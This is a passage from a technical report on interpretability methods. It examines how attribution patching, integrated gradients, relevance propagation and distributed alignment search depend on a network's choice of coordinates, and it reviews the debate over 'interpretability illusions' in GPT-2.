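In the example above, this gives the exact answer of −4.39. For all queries and keys together, the extra work takes less compute than two forward passes. The first step patches the queries or keys and computes the resulting attention weights exactly, through the softmax. It is therefore invariant under any invertible re-coding of the queries or keys, even a nonlinear one, that the network undoes before taking dot products. The linear approximation starts at the attention weights, which no permitted reparameterization changes.

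AtP\* also addresses cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. A component may raise the output directly by 5 and lower it by 4.5 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the second part by 10%, the estimate falls to 0.05, a tenth of the true effect. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the estimates with a small correction for the missing layer. Blocking the gradient amounts to holding the layer's output at its base value. Unlike zero ablation, it doesn't depend on the choice of origin, because shifting the origin doesn't change gradients.

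In the paper's plotted factual-recall example on Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention sites came from the treatment of queries and keys. The correction for cancellation helped less when results were averaged over many prompts. Kramár and colleagues judged the methods by how well each ranked components, so their results are not evidence that the estimated effect sizes are right.

### Other scores from the same gradients

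Several common scores reuse the gradient without the full product, and they survive fewer changes of coordinates.

| Score | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching, whole site | Any affine map |
| One attribution score per coordinate | Reordering, and shifting or stretching each coordinate |
| Gradient times activation, summed over the site | Linear maps, but not shifts |
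| Length of the gradient | Rotations, reflections and shifts |

Gradient scores for individual units depend on the coordinates exactly as much as patching those units does. In the earlier example, where a layer's two units add up to the output, the base state is (1, 2) and the source state is (5, 7). The units score 4 and 5 before the 45-degree rotation, and 9 and 0 after it. Patching each unit changes the output by these same amounts.

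*Gradient times activation.* *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution patching and integrated gradients (explained below), two fast ways to estimate which sparse autoencoder features drive a behavior. Its experiments use integrated gradients because attribution patching underestimated effects in some early layers. When there is only one prompt and no source run, the paper sets the source value to zero, so the attribution patching score becomes minus the activation times the gradient. This score estimates the effect of zero ablation and, like zero ablation, depends on where the origin is. For the attention head whose average value was 3 and whose output weight was 2, the score is −6. Adding 5 to the value bias and compensating in the output bias changes the score to −16. Zero is a less arbitrary reference for the autoencoder features, because a feature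 at zero is inactive.

The length of a gradient can depend on the parameterization. In the example, the gradient (2, 1) has length 2.24, but stretching the first coordinate by 3 turns it into (2/3, 1), which has length 1.20. Comparing gradient lengths therefore requires choosing how to measure distance at the site, and so does steering a model along its gradient.

### Integrated gradients

Using gradients along the whole path from base to source avoids much of the error. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced this method, integrated gradients, to divide credit for an output among the input features. The credit for coordinate i is its change times the average of its partial derivative along the straight line between the two points:

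credit for i = (h_s,i − h_b,i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hᵢ(h_b + t(h_s − h_b)) dt

The credits add up to F(h_s) − F(h_b) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. At a single internal site, the total therefore equals the patching effect in any smooth coordinates. In practice, a finite number of steps approximates the integral, so the total again depends somewhat on the coordinates. In the cube example, averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced midpoints gives 1.96 instead of 2.

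The way integrated gradients divides credit among coordinates is not invariant. For the network that outputs h₁h₂ + r, it assigns 7 to h₁ and 6 to h₂. Storing h₁³ instead of h₁ doesn't mix the coordinates, but it changes these values to about 6.08 and 6.92. This happens because a straight line in the new coordinates is a curve in the old ones, so the method averages the gradient over different states. Rotation keeps the line straight, but the credit then goes to new coordinates that are combinations of the old ones.

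Shifting or rescaling each coordinate separately preserves the division of credit. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls this affine scale invariance and gives the example of temperature, whose credit shouldn't depend on whether the model receives Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) had already proved it for a wider class of methods, using the same cancellation as in attribution patching. The property also helps justify the straight path used by integrated gradients. Other researchers found counterexamples to Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that if affine scale invariance is also required, integrated gradients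 is the only such method whose paths never reverse direction in any coordinate.

The 2017 paper is also an early source for the requirement that explanations ignore redundant weights. Its axiom of implementation invariance requires identical credits for any two networks with the same outputs on all inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that training might reach either of two equivalent weight settings, and that credits should not depend on which. Gradients with respect to the input satisfy the axiom because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps.

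This requirement makes sense for inputs, since both networks have the same inputs. It doesn't apply to internal sites, because two networks that behave alike may have no corresponding internal states. In the earlier example, one network read the stored copy *a* and another read the copy *b*. The gradient with respect to *a* is correctly 1 in the first network and 0 in the second.

### Relevance propagation

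Sundararajan and colleagues showed that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) violates implementation invariance. LRP passes credit backward through a network using a different rule for each kind of layer, and these rules don't follow the chain rule as derivatives do. Still, a version of LRP approximates patching better than the plain gradient does in some tests.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) keeps the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with coefficients from LRP. Its rules treat the length in a normalization layer as constant, as Nanda suggested, along with attention weights and the gating part of smooth activation functions. The paper tests the method on 100 pairs of sentences in which a model has to name the person who receives an object. For the outputs of the neuron blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution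 patching and 0.956 for RelP. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

The constants in these rules, such as the length of a state and the attention weights, are the same in every permitted copy of a transformer, so the rules can be compatible with the transformer's linear re-codings. But some LRP rules for linear layers weight positive contributions more than negative ones, and a rotation can change which contributions are positive.

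RelP's estimates also depend on how a network computes its function. Suppose one network divides a positive number by its own length and another always outputs 1. Both output 1 for every positive input, so patching 3 in place of 1 changes neither output. But RelP holds the length constant, which gives an estimated effect of 2 for the first network and 0 for the second. The same rule was exact for (1, 0) and (0, 1) because those states had equal lengths. Holding attention weights constant causes a similar error, since a component that only changes where later heads attend gets a score of zero. AtP\* recomputes those weights because changes in them can affect the output. RelP's high correlations are good evidence that its assumptions suit this task, but they may not suit others.

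### Gradients at the base state and at the midpoint

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, analyze what attribution patching estimates and how its error behaves. For each pair of inputs, let w be the gradient and Δ the change in the state. They average the matrix wΔᵀ over pairs and make the result symmetric. When w is the gradient at the base state, the trace of this matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the average attribution patching score (Remark 10). The trace is the first-order effect of patching the whole site, so attribution patching estimates that effect and not the effect of any subspace. An affine re-coding changes the matrix's entries but not its trace.

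They also compute the trace with the gradient halfway between the base and source states. This is usually more accurate, with an error of third order in Δ instead of second. Their Proposition 9 compares the two estimates at the readout, the last state before the final normalization and unembedding, where patching has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. It assumes a mirrored test set, which contains every pair a second time with base and source exchanged. Averaging a pair with its mirror averages the gradients at the two ends of the path, which is the trapezoid rule for the integral of the gradient along that path. Using the midpoint gradient is the midpoint rule. To leading order, the midpoint error is −1/2 times the trapezoid error, so these errors cancel in Simpson's rule, which adds one third of the trapezoid value to two thirds of the midpoint value.

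The one-number example, where the true effect is 2, shows how far each improvement helps.

| Estimate | Site stores h | Site stores h³ | Site stores log h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the base state | 2 | 8.67 | 1.10 |
| Gradient at the base state, plus second-order term | 2 | −66.4 | 1.70 |
| Average of the gradients at both ends | 2 | 4.81 | 2.20 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 2 | 1.49 | 1.90 |
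| Simpson's rule | 2 | 2.60 | 2.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For the logarithm, the estimate that uses both ends has an error of 0.20 and the midpoint estimate has an error of −0.10, as the proposition predicts. For the cube, the errors are 2.81 and −0.51, which do not fit the prediction because the patch is too large for the leading term to dominate. All the estimates in the table are invariant under affine maps, because these maps preserve midpoints and straight lines.

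Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the prediction on mirrored tasks in thirteen language models. The two errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 cases where neither was zero, and the median ratio was −0.52. They left out Gemma-2-9B, which passes its final scores through another nonlinear function, and they say they decided this after seeing its results. The test is convincing for the readout, where only the normalization and the unembedding follow, but it doesn't show that the approximation is this good at earlier sites.

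### How well the estimates match real patching

Results at earlier sites are mixed. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied attribution patching to connections between components and found that it correlated only weakly with real patching (R² = 0.27) and overestimated effects by about a factor of two. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two methods (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. For one type of change to the instructions, attribution patching predicted its largest positive effect, but real patching gave a negative one.

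Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's error on the five components with the largest true effects in each of fourteen combinations of model and task. The error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Rankings were more accurate in some cases. When GPT-2 had to name the person who receives an object, attribution patching recovered 95% of the 20 most important heads. But one head that ranked seventh by real patching ranked 27th by attribution patching, because the estimate of its effect was 4.4 times too small.

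They trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network instead of the nonlinearity next to the patched component. Across three model families, the full network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). If they are right, moving the patching site past one activation function often won't be enough to fix the error. But the choice of site still seems to matter for neurons. A second-order correction removed 56 to 67% of the error for neurons before the activation function but only 2 to 7% after it, which they attribute to the response being nearly linear after the activation.

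The second-order correction is ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives at the base state. Affine maps do not change it, for the same reason that they do not change the first-order term. On the task with two names, the correction reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4% on Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 22.3% to 47.5% on Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large, as in the cube example. Splitting each Pythia-410M patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18.0%. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients for individual heads would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more.

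Gradient estimates can also be corrected with a few real patches. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors of many components share a sign. They patch a small sample of components and add the median error to the estimates for the rest. On neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. Errors also recur across prompts of the same task, and corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in components' average effects on factual completion by 75 to 79%, without any patching on the new prompts. These corrections are differences between outputs, so they keep the affine invariance of the original estimates.

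Most researchers don't need an accurate estimate for every component. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching to make a shortlist and then patch the components on it. The results for those components have the full invariance of patching, but the choice of site can still determine which components are left off the list. To limit this risk, they also patch random subsets of the components left off and use the results to put a statistical upper bound on the largest effect among them.

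## Which changes of coordinates leave a subspace interchange unchanged

In whole-site patching the researcher chooses a site and nothing inside it, so a change of coordinates has nothing to disturb. A subspace interchange adds a projection P:

h_new = h_b + P(h_s − h_b)

After a change of coordinates, the researcher can reuse the same matrix P, translate P into the new coordinates, or search for a subspace again. Each option preserves the result under a different set of coordinate changes. The derivations and small examples below are this report's own, based on the formula.

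### What a subspace leaves open

To replace the part of a state that lies in a subspace, we have to split the state into that part and a remainder, and the subspace alone doesn't determine the split. *NObSP* (2026), a method for breaking a network's function into components, defines a projection using a target subspace and a reference subspace. The projection moves a vector parallel to the reference until the vector reaches the target, so anything in the reference projects to zero. In an interchange, the reference contains the part of the state that keeps its base value.

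Suppose the base state is (1, 2), the source state is (5, 7), and the target is the first axis. The states differ by (4, 5).

- If the reference is the second axis, the difference splits into (4, 0) and (0, 5). The patched state is (5, 2).
- If the reference is the line through (−1, 1), the difference splits into (9, 0) and (−5, 5). The patched state is (10, 2).

Both patches move the state along the first axis and leave the second coordinate at 2, but one moves it by 4 and the other by 9. If the network outputs the sum of the two coordinates, the patched outputs are 7 and 12, so "patching the first axis" describes two different experiments.

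An orthogonal projection fixes the reference by convention as the set of all directions at right angles to the target. An oblique projection can have any other complementary reference. For a single direction, we can write either kind as P = vwᵀ with wᵀv = 1, where w determines how much of the difference to transfer and v determines the direction in which to add it. Both patches above use v = (1, 0), but the first has w = (1, 0) and the second has w = (1, 1).

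### Reusing the same matrix

Let the new coordinates be h′ = Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. A constant shift would cancel, since the formula uses only a difference between states. If we apply the old P in the new coordinates, the state changes by PA(h_s − h_b). The later layers then undo A, so the experiment is the same as using A⁻¹PA in place of P in the original network.

The interchange gives the same result for every pair of states only if A⁻¹PA = P, or equivalently AP = PA. This holds when A maps the target into itself and the reference into itself, so that it changes coordinates within each separately. Some pairs may give the same output even when this condition fails, for example because the difference has no effect on the later layers' output.

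It isn't enough for A to preserve the target. Consider the shear whose matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which replaces (h₁, h₂) with (h₁ + h₂, h₂):

1. The base state (1, 2) becomes (3, 2), and the source state (5, 7) becomes (12, 7).
2. Patching the first coordinate gives (12, 2).
3. Undoing the shear gives (10, 2), whereas patching the first coordinate of the original network gives (5, 2).

The shear leaves the first axis in place but sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), which changes the reference. Patching the first coordinate after the shear is the same experiment as the oblique patch above, so checking only that the subspace is unchanged does not guarantee the same result.

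Stretching a neuron commutes with patching it, so the researcher can reuse the same matrix. Most rotations of the residual stream mix the target with the reference, so reuse fails. Reuse is safe for every subspace only if the change of coordinates A maps every line to itself, which means A must be a multiple of the identity matrix.

### Carrying the projection along

The remedy is to translate P into the new coordinates:

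P′ = APA⁻¹

Applying P′ to the new difference A(h_s − h_b) gives AP(h_s − h_b), which is the old change written in the new coordinates. The later layers undo A, so the output is the same as before. This works for every invertible linear map A. For the shear, P′ has rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). The interchange changes the state from (3, 2) to (7, 2), and undoing the shear gives (5, 2), which matches the result of the interchange in the original coordinates.

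The translated projection may no longer be orthogonal. *Nonlinear non-extensive approach for identification of structured information* (2009) gives the standard criterion: a projection is orthogonal if and only if it is self-adjoint, which for a matrix of real numbers means equal to its transpose. The P′ in the shear example fails this test, although the original P passes it. In general, if P is orthogonal:

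1. P equals its transpose, so the transpose of P′ is A⁻ᵀPAᵀ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A.
2. For P′ to be orthogonal, this has to equal APA⁻¹.
3. Multiplying both sides by Aᵀ on the left and A on the right turns the condition into AᵀAP = PAᵀA.

So P′ is orthogonal exactly when AᵀA commutes with P. This holds for every orthogonal P only if AᵀA is a multiple of the identity, which makes A a rotation or reflection, possibly scaled.

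Stretching coordinates breaks this condition for many subspaces. Suppose a network stores one variable along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so an orthogonal projection separates the variables. Stretching the first coordinate by 3, as in the cosine similarity example, turns the directions into (3, 1) and (3, −1). The orthogonal projection onto (3, 1) now maps (3, −1) to (2.4, 0.8), so 80% of any change in the second variable is added to the first. Separating the variables now requires an oblique projection.

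Whether this matters depends on the site. In a residual stream with RMSNorm or LayerNorm, every permitted change of coordinates keeps orthogonal projections orthogonal. The changes permitted for ReLU neurons, a head's values and the final hidden state may not, so a projection there can be orthogonal in one parameterization of a network but not in another.

This doesn't imply that a network stores its variables at right angles, even in the residual stream. Rotations preserve the angle between two directions, so two variables stored 60 degrees apart would stay 60 degrees apart in every rotated copy of the network.

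### Searching for the subspace again

A researcher who uses DAS on a re-coded network would normally train a new projection instead of translating an old one. A projection P′ has the same effect in the new network as A⁻¹P′A in the old one, so the two projections get the same score. The best achievable score is therefore the same in both networks if translating any projection in the class that the method searches gives another projection in that class.

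Lee and Kondor apply the same requirement to probes. If a probe f reads a property from a state, f composed with the inverse change of coordinates reads it from the re-coded state. They point out that unless the family of probes is closed under this operation, a property can seem accessible in one coordinate system and inaccessible in another. In a synthetic test, they rewrote a full quadratic probe for new coordinates, and its scores matched the old ones to about eleven decimal places. A quadratic probe restricted to 50 chosen terms did worse after the change than always guessing the mean, because the same 50 terms now represented different functions.

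The AND network from the discussion of unrestricted maps shows how a missing projection can lower an interchange score. The network stores its inputs as (x₁, x₂) and outputs "true" if they add up to more than 1.5. We want to swap x₁ while keeping x₂. The orthogonal projection onto the first axis does this for all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, so its IIA is 100%.

We now shear the hidden state, which the weights can absorb because no nonlinearity acts on it. The network outputs "true" if the new first coordinate is more than 1.5. For the base input (0, 1) and the source input (1, 0), the algorithm's answer after the swap is "true", and the sheared states are (1, 1) and (1, 0). An interchange that uses the orthogonal projection onto a line at angle θ changes the base's first coordinate from 1 to 1 − cos θ sin θ. This is never more than 1.5, so no such projection can produce the right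 answer for this pair. At θ = −30° the other 15 pairs are right, so the best possible IIA with an orthogonal projection onto a line is 15/16, or about 94%. The oblique projection P′ still produces the right answer for all 16 pairs.

If we rotated the hidden state instead, a new search could find the rotated version of the original projection, and the best IIA would stay at 100%.

| Class searched | Linear changes that leave the best score the same |
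|---|---|
| Any group of neurons of a given size | Reordering and rescaling neurons |
| Orthogonal projections of a given rank | Rotations, reflections and a uniform scale |
| All projections of a given rank, including oblique ones | All invertible linear maps |

If the search allows arbitrary invertible re-codings, the best score stays the same even under nonlinear maps, but a perfect score then carries almost no information. In general, the larger classes in the table are invariant under more changes but also give the search more freedom to fit the algorithm. In a state with n coordinates, choosing an orthogonal projection of rank k takes k(n − k) numbers, and choosing an oblique one takes twice as many. For a single direction among 4,096 coordinates, the counts are 4,095 and 8,190.

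We could get the wider invariance without the extra freedom by using the data to determine the reference. If the states vary in every direction over a chosen set of inputs, each target subspace has a reference that makes the replaced part and the held part uncorrelated over those inputs. A linear change of coordinates doesn't affect whether two quantities are correlated, so it transforms this reference together with the target. The researcher would rescale the states to have equal variance in all directions and no correlations, then run an ordinary orthogonal search. But the result would then depend on the inputs used to measure the correlations, and a state with thousands of coordinates requires many inputs.

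### Which projections published methods search

In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues define interventions that can re-code the state with any invertible function before the swap. Their method assumes this function is a rotation, because nonlinear maps are harder to implement efficiently. It searches over orthogonal matrices and fixes the number of swapped dimensions in advance.

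Sutter and colleagues note that the original description of the method mentions rotations, but the software uses orthogonal matrices, which include reflections. They say this doesn't affect the method's power. This follows from the formula, because reversing one of the new axes turns a rotation into a reflection but doesn't change which subspace the method swaps or which it holds fixed.

Only the swapped subspace matters in an orthogonal search, so there is no need to learn the whole matrix. *RAVEL* (2024), which evaluates methods for separating the attributes that a language model represents, learns just the k orthogonal vectors that span the subspace. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) does the same. Both save computation and still search the same class of subspaces as the original method.

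*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to fix the number of dimensions. Its method, Boundless DAS, learns the boundaries between the subspaces along with an orthogonal matrix. During training, a coordinate can come partly from the base and partly from the source. In the final evaluation, each coordinate comes entirely from one or the other, so the result is again an orthogonal projection. The paper applies the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters and 4,096 coordinates per state.

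These methods fit the residual stream of an RMSNorm model well, since every permitted change preserves the class they search. They fit less well in one of the original DAS experiments, which used a network of ReLU layers. A copy of that network with rescaled neurons could have a different best IIA. The experiment's brute-force baseline considers only windows of neighboring neurons, so even reordering the neurons in a layer could change its score of 0.60.

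Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write the intervention with a general invertible matrix W:

h_new = W⁻¹((I − D)Wh_b + DWh_s)

I is the identity matrix, and D keeps the coordinates to be swapped and sets the rest to zero. The formula is a subspace interchange with P = W⁻¹DW. Every projection has this form for some W, so the formula covers oblique projections, and any invertible linear change of coordinates gives another interchange of the same form.

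The matrices Grant and colleagues trained in their synthetic experiments form a much narrower class. Each is a symmetric matrix K with positive eigenvalues, multiplied by a diagonal matrix. If the method swaps the first re-coded coordinate, the first diagonal entry of P is the first diagonal entry of K times that of K⁻¹, because the diagonal factors cancel. This product is always at least 1 because K is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. The orthogonal projection onto a line at 45 degrees has 1/2 in that position, and the projection onto the second axis has 0, so no matrix in the class produces either projection. The class also isn't closed under rotations, or even under swapping two coordinates. In their experiment on a large language model, they used Boundless DAS, which doesn't have this problem.

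So "DAS with a linear map" can refer to searches that are invariant to quite different changes of coordinates. To judge a reported score, readers need to know which class of matrices the code could reach.

### Whether the training treats all rotations alike

Closure under a change of coordinates guarantees that the best achievable score stays the same, but papers report the best score that training found. Geiger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both optimize with stochastic gradient descent and report the best result from three random seeds. Wu and colleagues explain that training can get stuck in local optima.

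Whether training finds corresponding solutions in a rotated copy of the network depends on how the code stores the orthogonal matrix. The code can store it as Q₀exp(S), where Q₀ is a fixed starting matrix and S is an antisymmetric matrix whose entries are trained. If we rotate the network by A and replace Q₀ with AQ₀, the score is the same function of S as before. Every optimizer, including Adam, then takes the same steps in both copies, up to rounding.

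The code could instead store the coordinates of the k direction vectors as trainable numbers. Plain gradient descent still takes corresponding steps in the two copies if the method used to keep the vectors at right angles is compatible with rotation. Adam doesn't, for the same reason that it creates special axes in the residual stream.

The initial matrix also matters. If the code draws it uniformly from all orthogonal matrices and the updates work the same way in rotated coordinates, individual runs will differ between the copies, but their results will follow the same distribution. If every run starts from the identity matrix, the search favors subspaces near the current axes, and rotating the coordinates changes which subspaces those are.

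In an oblique search, even plain gradient descent takes steps that depend on the choice of coordinates. Stretching a coordinate by a factor of 3 makes the gradient step 9 times larger, in the original units, for the entries of W that multiply that coordinate. The best achievable score stays the same, but training may be more or less likely to reach it.

Lee and Kondor give evidence that this kind of problem can be serious for probes. They took 29 coordinates derived from the states of Pythia-70m, applied 20 random affine changes, and retrained several kinds of probe after each one. They scored the probes by AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes averaged 0.969, with a standard deviation of 0.0008 across the coordinate systems. Small neural networks with a matched number of parameters averaged 0.848, with a standard deviation of 0.19. If the first layer of such a network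 is a full weight matrix with biases, it can compensate for any affine change, so these networks can represent the same functions in every coordinate system. In that case, the instability must come from training, including weight initialization and regularization.

### Rotating a model and rerunning the analysis

Researchers don't need to settle all this by reading code, because they can test it directly:

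1. *Make a copy.* For a residual stream with RMSNorm, rotate the weights as SliceGPT does before it deletes any coordinates. For other sites, use the changes that their architecture permits, such as separate rescalings of ReLU neurons.
2. *Check the copy.* Confirm that the outputs agree up to rounding. Then translate a saved projection into the new coordinates and check that the patched outputs agree too. If they don't, the copy or the patching code has a bug.
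3. *Rerun everything.* Repeat the preprocessing, the choice of layer, the training of the projection and the selection of the best seed, without using any result from the original model.
4. *Measure ordinary variation.* Rerun the analysis on the original model with new random seeds.
5. *Compare.* Translate the new projection back as A⁻¹P′A. Compare its score, and its effect on individual held-out pairs, with those of the original projection.

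If the copies differ by more than reruns of the original do, some step of the analysis depends on the coordinates. A single rotation may not reveal this dependence, so it is better to try several.

Karasan ran a test of this kind on a method that doesn't use interventions. The method selects a subspace of a model's states using the shuffling-based estimate of dimension from the background section, then uses that subspace to judge whether a text contains the evidence for a given answer. Karasan applied five rotations to each of five language models. On ten prompts, every rotated model produced the same tokens as before, and its log-probabilities changed by less than 0.0001. Yet the judgments changed for a median of 26% of the texts. As a control, Karasan reran the analysis with a new seed on four of the unrotated models, and none of 1,200 judgments changed.

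That control makes the result convincing because it rules out randomness in the method as the explanation. Two alternative scores that use only dot products between states changed by less than one part in ten million and distinguished the two kinds of text about as well, so the instability was avoidable. The size of the effect is specific to these five fairly small models and to the rotations used, most of which tend to spread large values across many coordinates.

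Lee and Kondor's experiment with retrained probes is another partial example, but they changed the coordinates of extracted states, not the model's weights. Nobody seems to have published the full test for DAS. According to the algebra, DAS should pass in a residual stream with RMSNorm, apart from differences due to initialization and the optimizer. Rescaling neurons would be a harder test, because the algebra doesn't guarantee that an orthogonal search at that site would pass.

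The comparison should cover the projections as well as the scores, because two searches could both reach an IIA of 95% with subspaces that don't correspond, even in the same coordinates. The claim about which subspace holds the variable would then change from one search to the other even though the score stayed the same.

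## Whether a learned subspace reports the network or the search

A method such as DAS searches through many subspaces and keeps one whose interchange changes the output as the chosen algorithm predicts. That subspace may be where the network stores a variable, or it may be a combination of directions that changes the output when patched but that the network otherwise never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how the second case can arise and calls it an interpretability illusion.

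### A direction made of an ignored part and an unused part

A patch along a direction can change the output only if the base and source states differ along that direction and the later layers respond to movement along it. Makelov and colleagues point out that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts. One part is *disconnected*, so it varies with the input but does not affect the later layers. The other is *dormant*, so it would affect the later layers if it changed, but no input changes it.

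Their toy network takes a number x, stores the state (x, 0, x), and reads it out with the weights (0, 2, 1), so it outputs x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the input to the output. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the first two units and leaves out the third. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

1. The states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4).
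2. Projecting this difference onto the direction gives (2, 2, 0).
3. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

This matches the source run's output, and patching the third unit or the whole layer also gives 5. But this patch leaves the third unit at its base value and sets the second unit to 2, a value no input produces. If the disconnected and dormant parts are at right angles, the strongest patch of this kind mixes them equally, as it does here.

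The size of this effect depends on the first unit's values, which have no influence on the function. We can therefore multiply that unit by 10 and leave the readout unchanged. We can also subtract the third unit from the first, an invertible change that sets the first unit to zero for every input. The table, calculated for this report, gives the output after each patch.

| Stored state | Patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | Patch the third unit | Patch the whole layer |
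|---|---|---|---|
| (x, 0, x) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (10x, 0, x) | 41 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 0, x) | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Multiplying the first unit by 10 increases the patch's effect on the output from 4 to 40. In the last version the patch has no effect. Translating the projection into the new coordinates would keep the effect at 4 each time, so the table doesn't prove that the original patch was meaningless, but it does show that the agreement between this direction and the third unit depends on how the network is written.

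The third unit's stability under these two changes doesn't make it the true location either. Makelov and colleagues rotate the hidden layer so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes one of the new axes. In the rotated network, this axis carries the input to the output, a second axis is disconnected, and the third is dormant. The old third unit is now a mixture of the disconnected and dormant axes. If we allow rotations of the layer, we can't tell from the toy network alone which direction is illusory.

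They accept this for the toy network. But they reply that in a real transformer, the corresponding change of coordinates would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer (a block of neurons) and the residual stream. They think this would give less principled explanations, because researchers have found that attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work. They therefore assume that the boundaries between components are real structure.

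### Name positions in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small on the task of naming the person who receives an object. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then repeats John's name as the giver, the model completes it with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, but that research had found no important role for it.

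They used DAS to learn one direction in the hidden neurons of this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched between prompts that differ only in the order of the two names. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. A reduction of 100% removes the model's preference, and a larger one reverses it. IIA is the share of prompts on which the model answered with the repeated name after the patch.

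| What is patched | Reduction in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on its output. Part of the learned direction lies in the space these directions span, and removing that part eliminates most of the learned direction's effect. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so the test of the residual direction removed only the part that doesn't affect the queries of three attention heads known to read the name position, which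 made little difference.

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer, so a direction inside it that removes almost half of the model's preference doesn't reflect the layer's overall effect. Makelov and colleagues also ran DAS on an MLP with random weights, scaled to produce outputs of the same size. For each patch, they added the change in the random MLP's output to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than the one in the trained MLP. This is probably their best evidence, because random weights contain no learned information about names.

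They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The neurons receive the relevant information from the stream, and some of it falls in directions that have no effect on the MLP's output. The output weights can also write in any direction of the stream, including the one that the later component reads. Both can be true even if the MLP plays no part in the task. The effect also occurs in larger subspaces. Intervening on a learned 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% after they separated the parts that don't affect the output from the rest, so that a difference in one could not cause a change in the other.

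One can also describe the same result as cancellation. In the toy network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, and patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. Perhaps the MLP in GPT-2 likewise contains two directions that both carry the name position and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they find it implausible because every MLP on the path, including one with random weights, would have to contain such directions.

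### A fact about geometry

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept most of the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". The directions in which a network's states vary across inputs need not be at right angles to the directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will usually have a part that later layers ignore. They see this as a fact about the geometry of representations, and would treat a well-supported example as evidence of latent causal structure.

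They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The model gets 91.6% of the original prompts right, so they read an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything in the MLP. In their own replication, DAS reached about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They object to the logit-difference score because it can change without changing any of the model's answers. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the other name taking the rest, the logit difference halves but the model still gives the same answer.

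Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this last point. Several heads share the position signal, so changing one component alone rarely flips the answer, but changing three components with effects of about 50% would. Both scores are useful. A researcher who checked the IIA would not have concluded that the MLP stores the name position, but the IIA doesn't explain why part of the layer has an effect that the whole layer lacks. A high IIA isn't a safeguard either, because in the residual stream the learned direction flips 74.8% of answers and the whole state flips only 54.8%.

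Wu and colleagues' reply is more convincing on a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned directions that change facts in GPT2-XL, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to match a trivial algorithm that returns the source run's answer, and would probably not work for other facts. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the test used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

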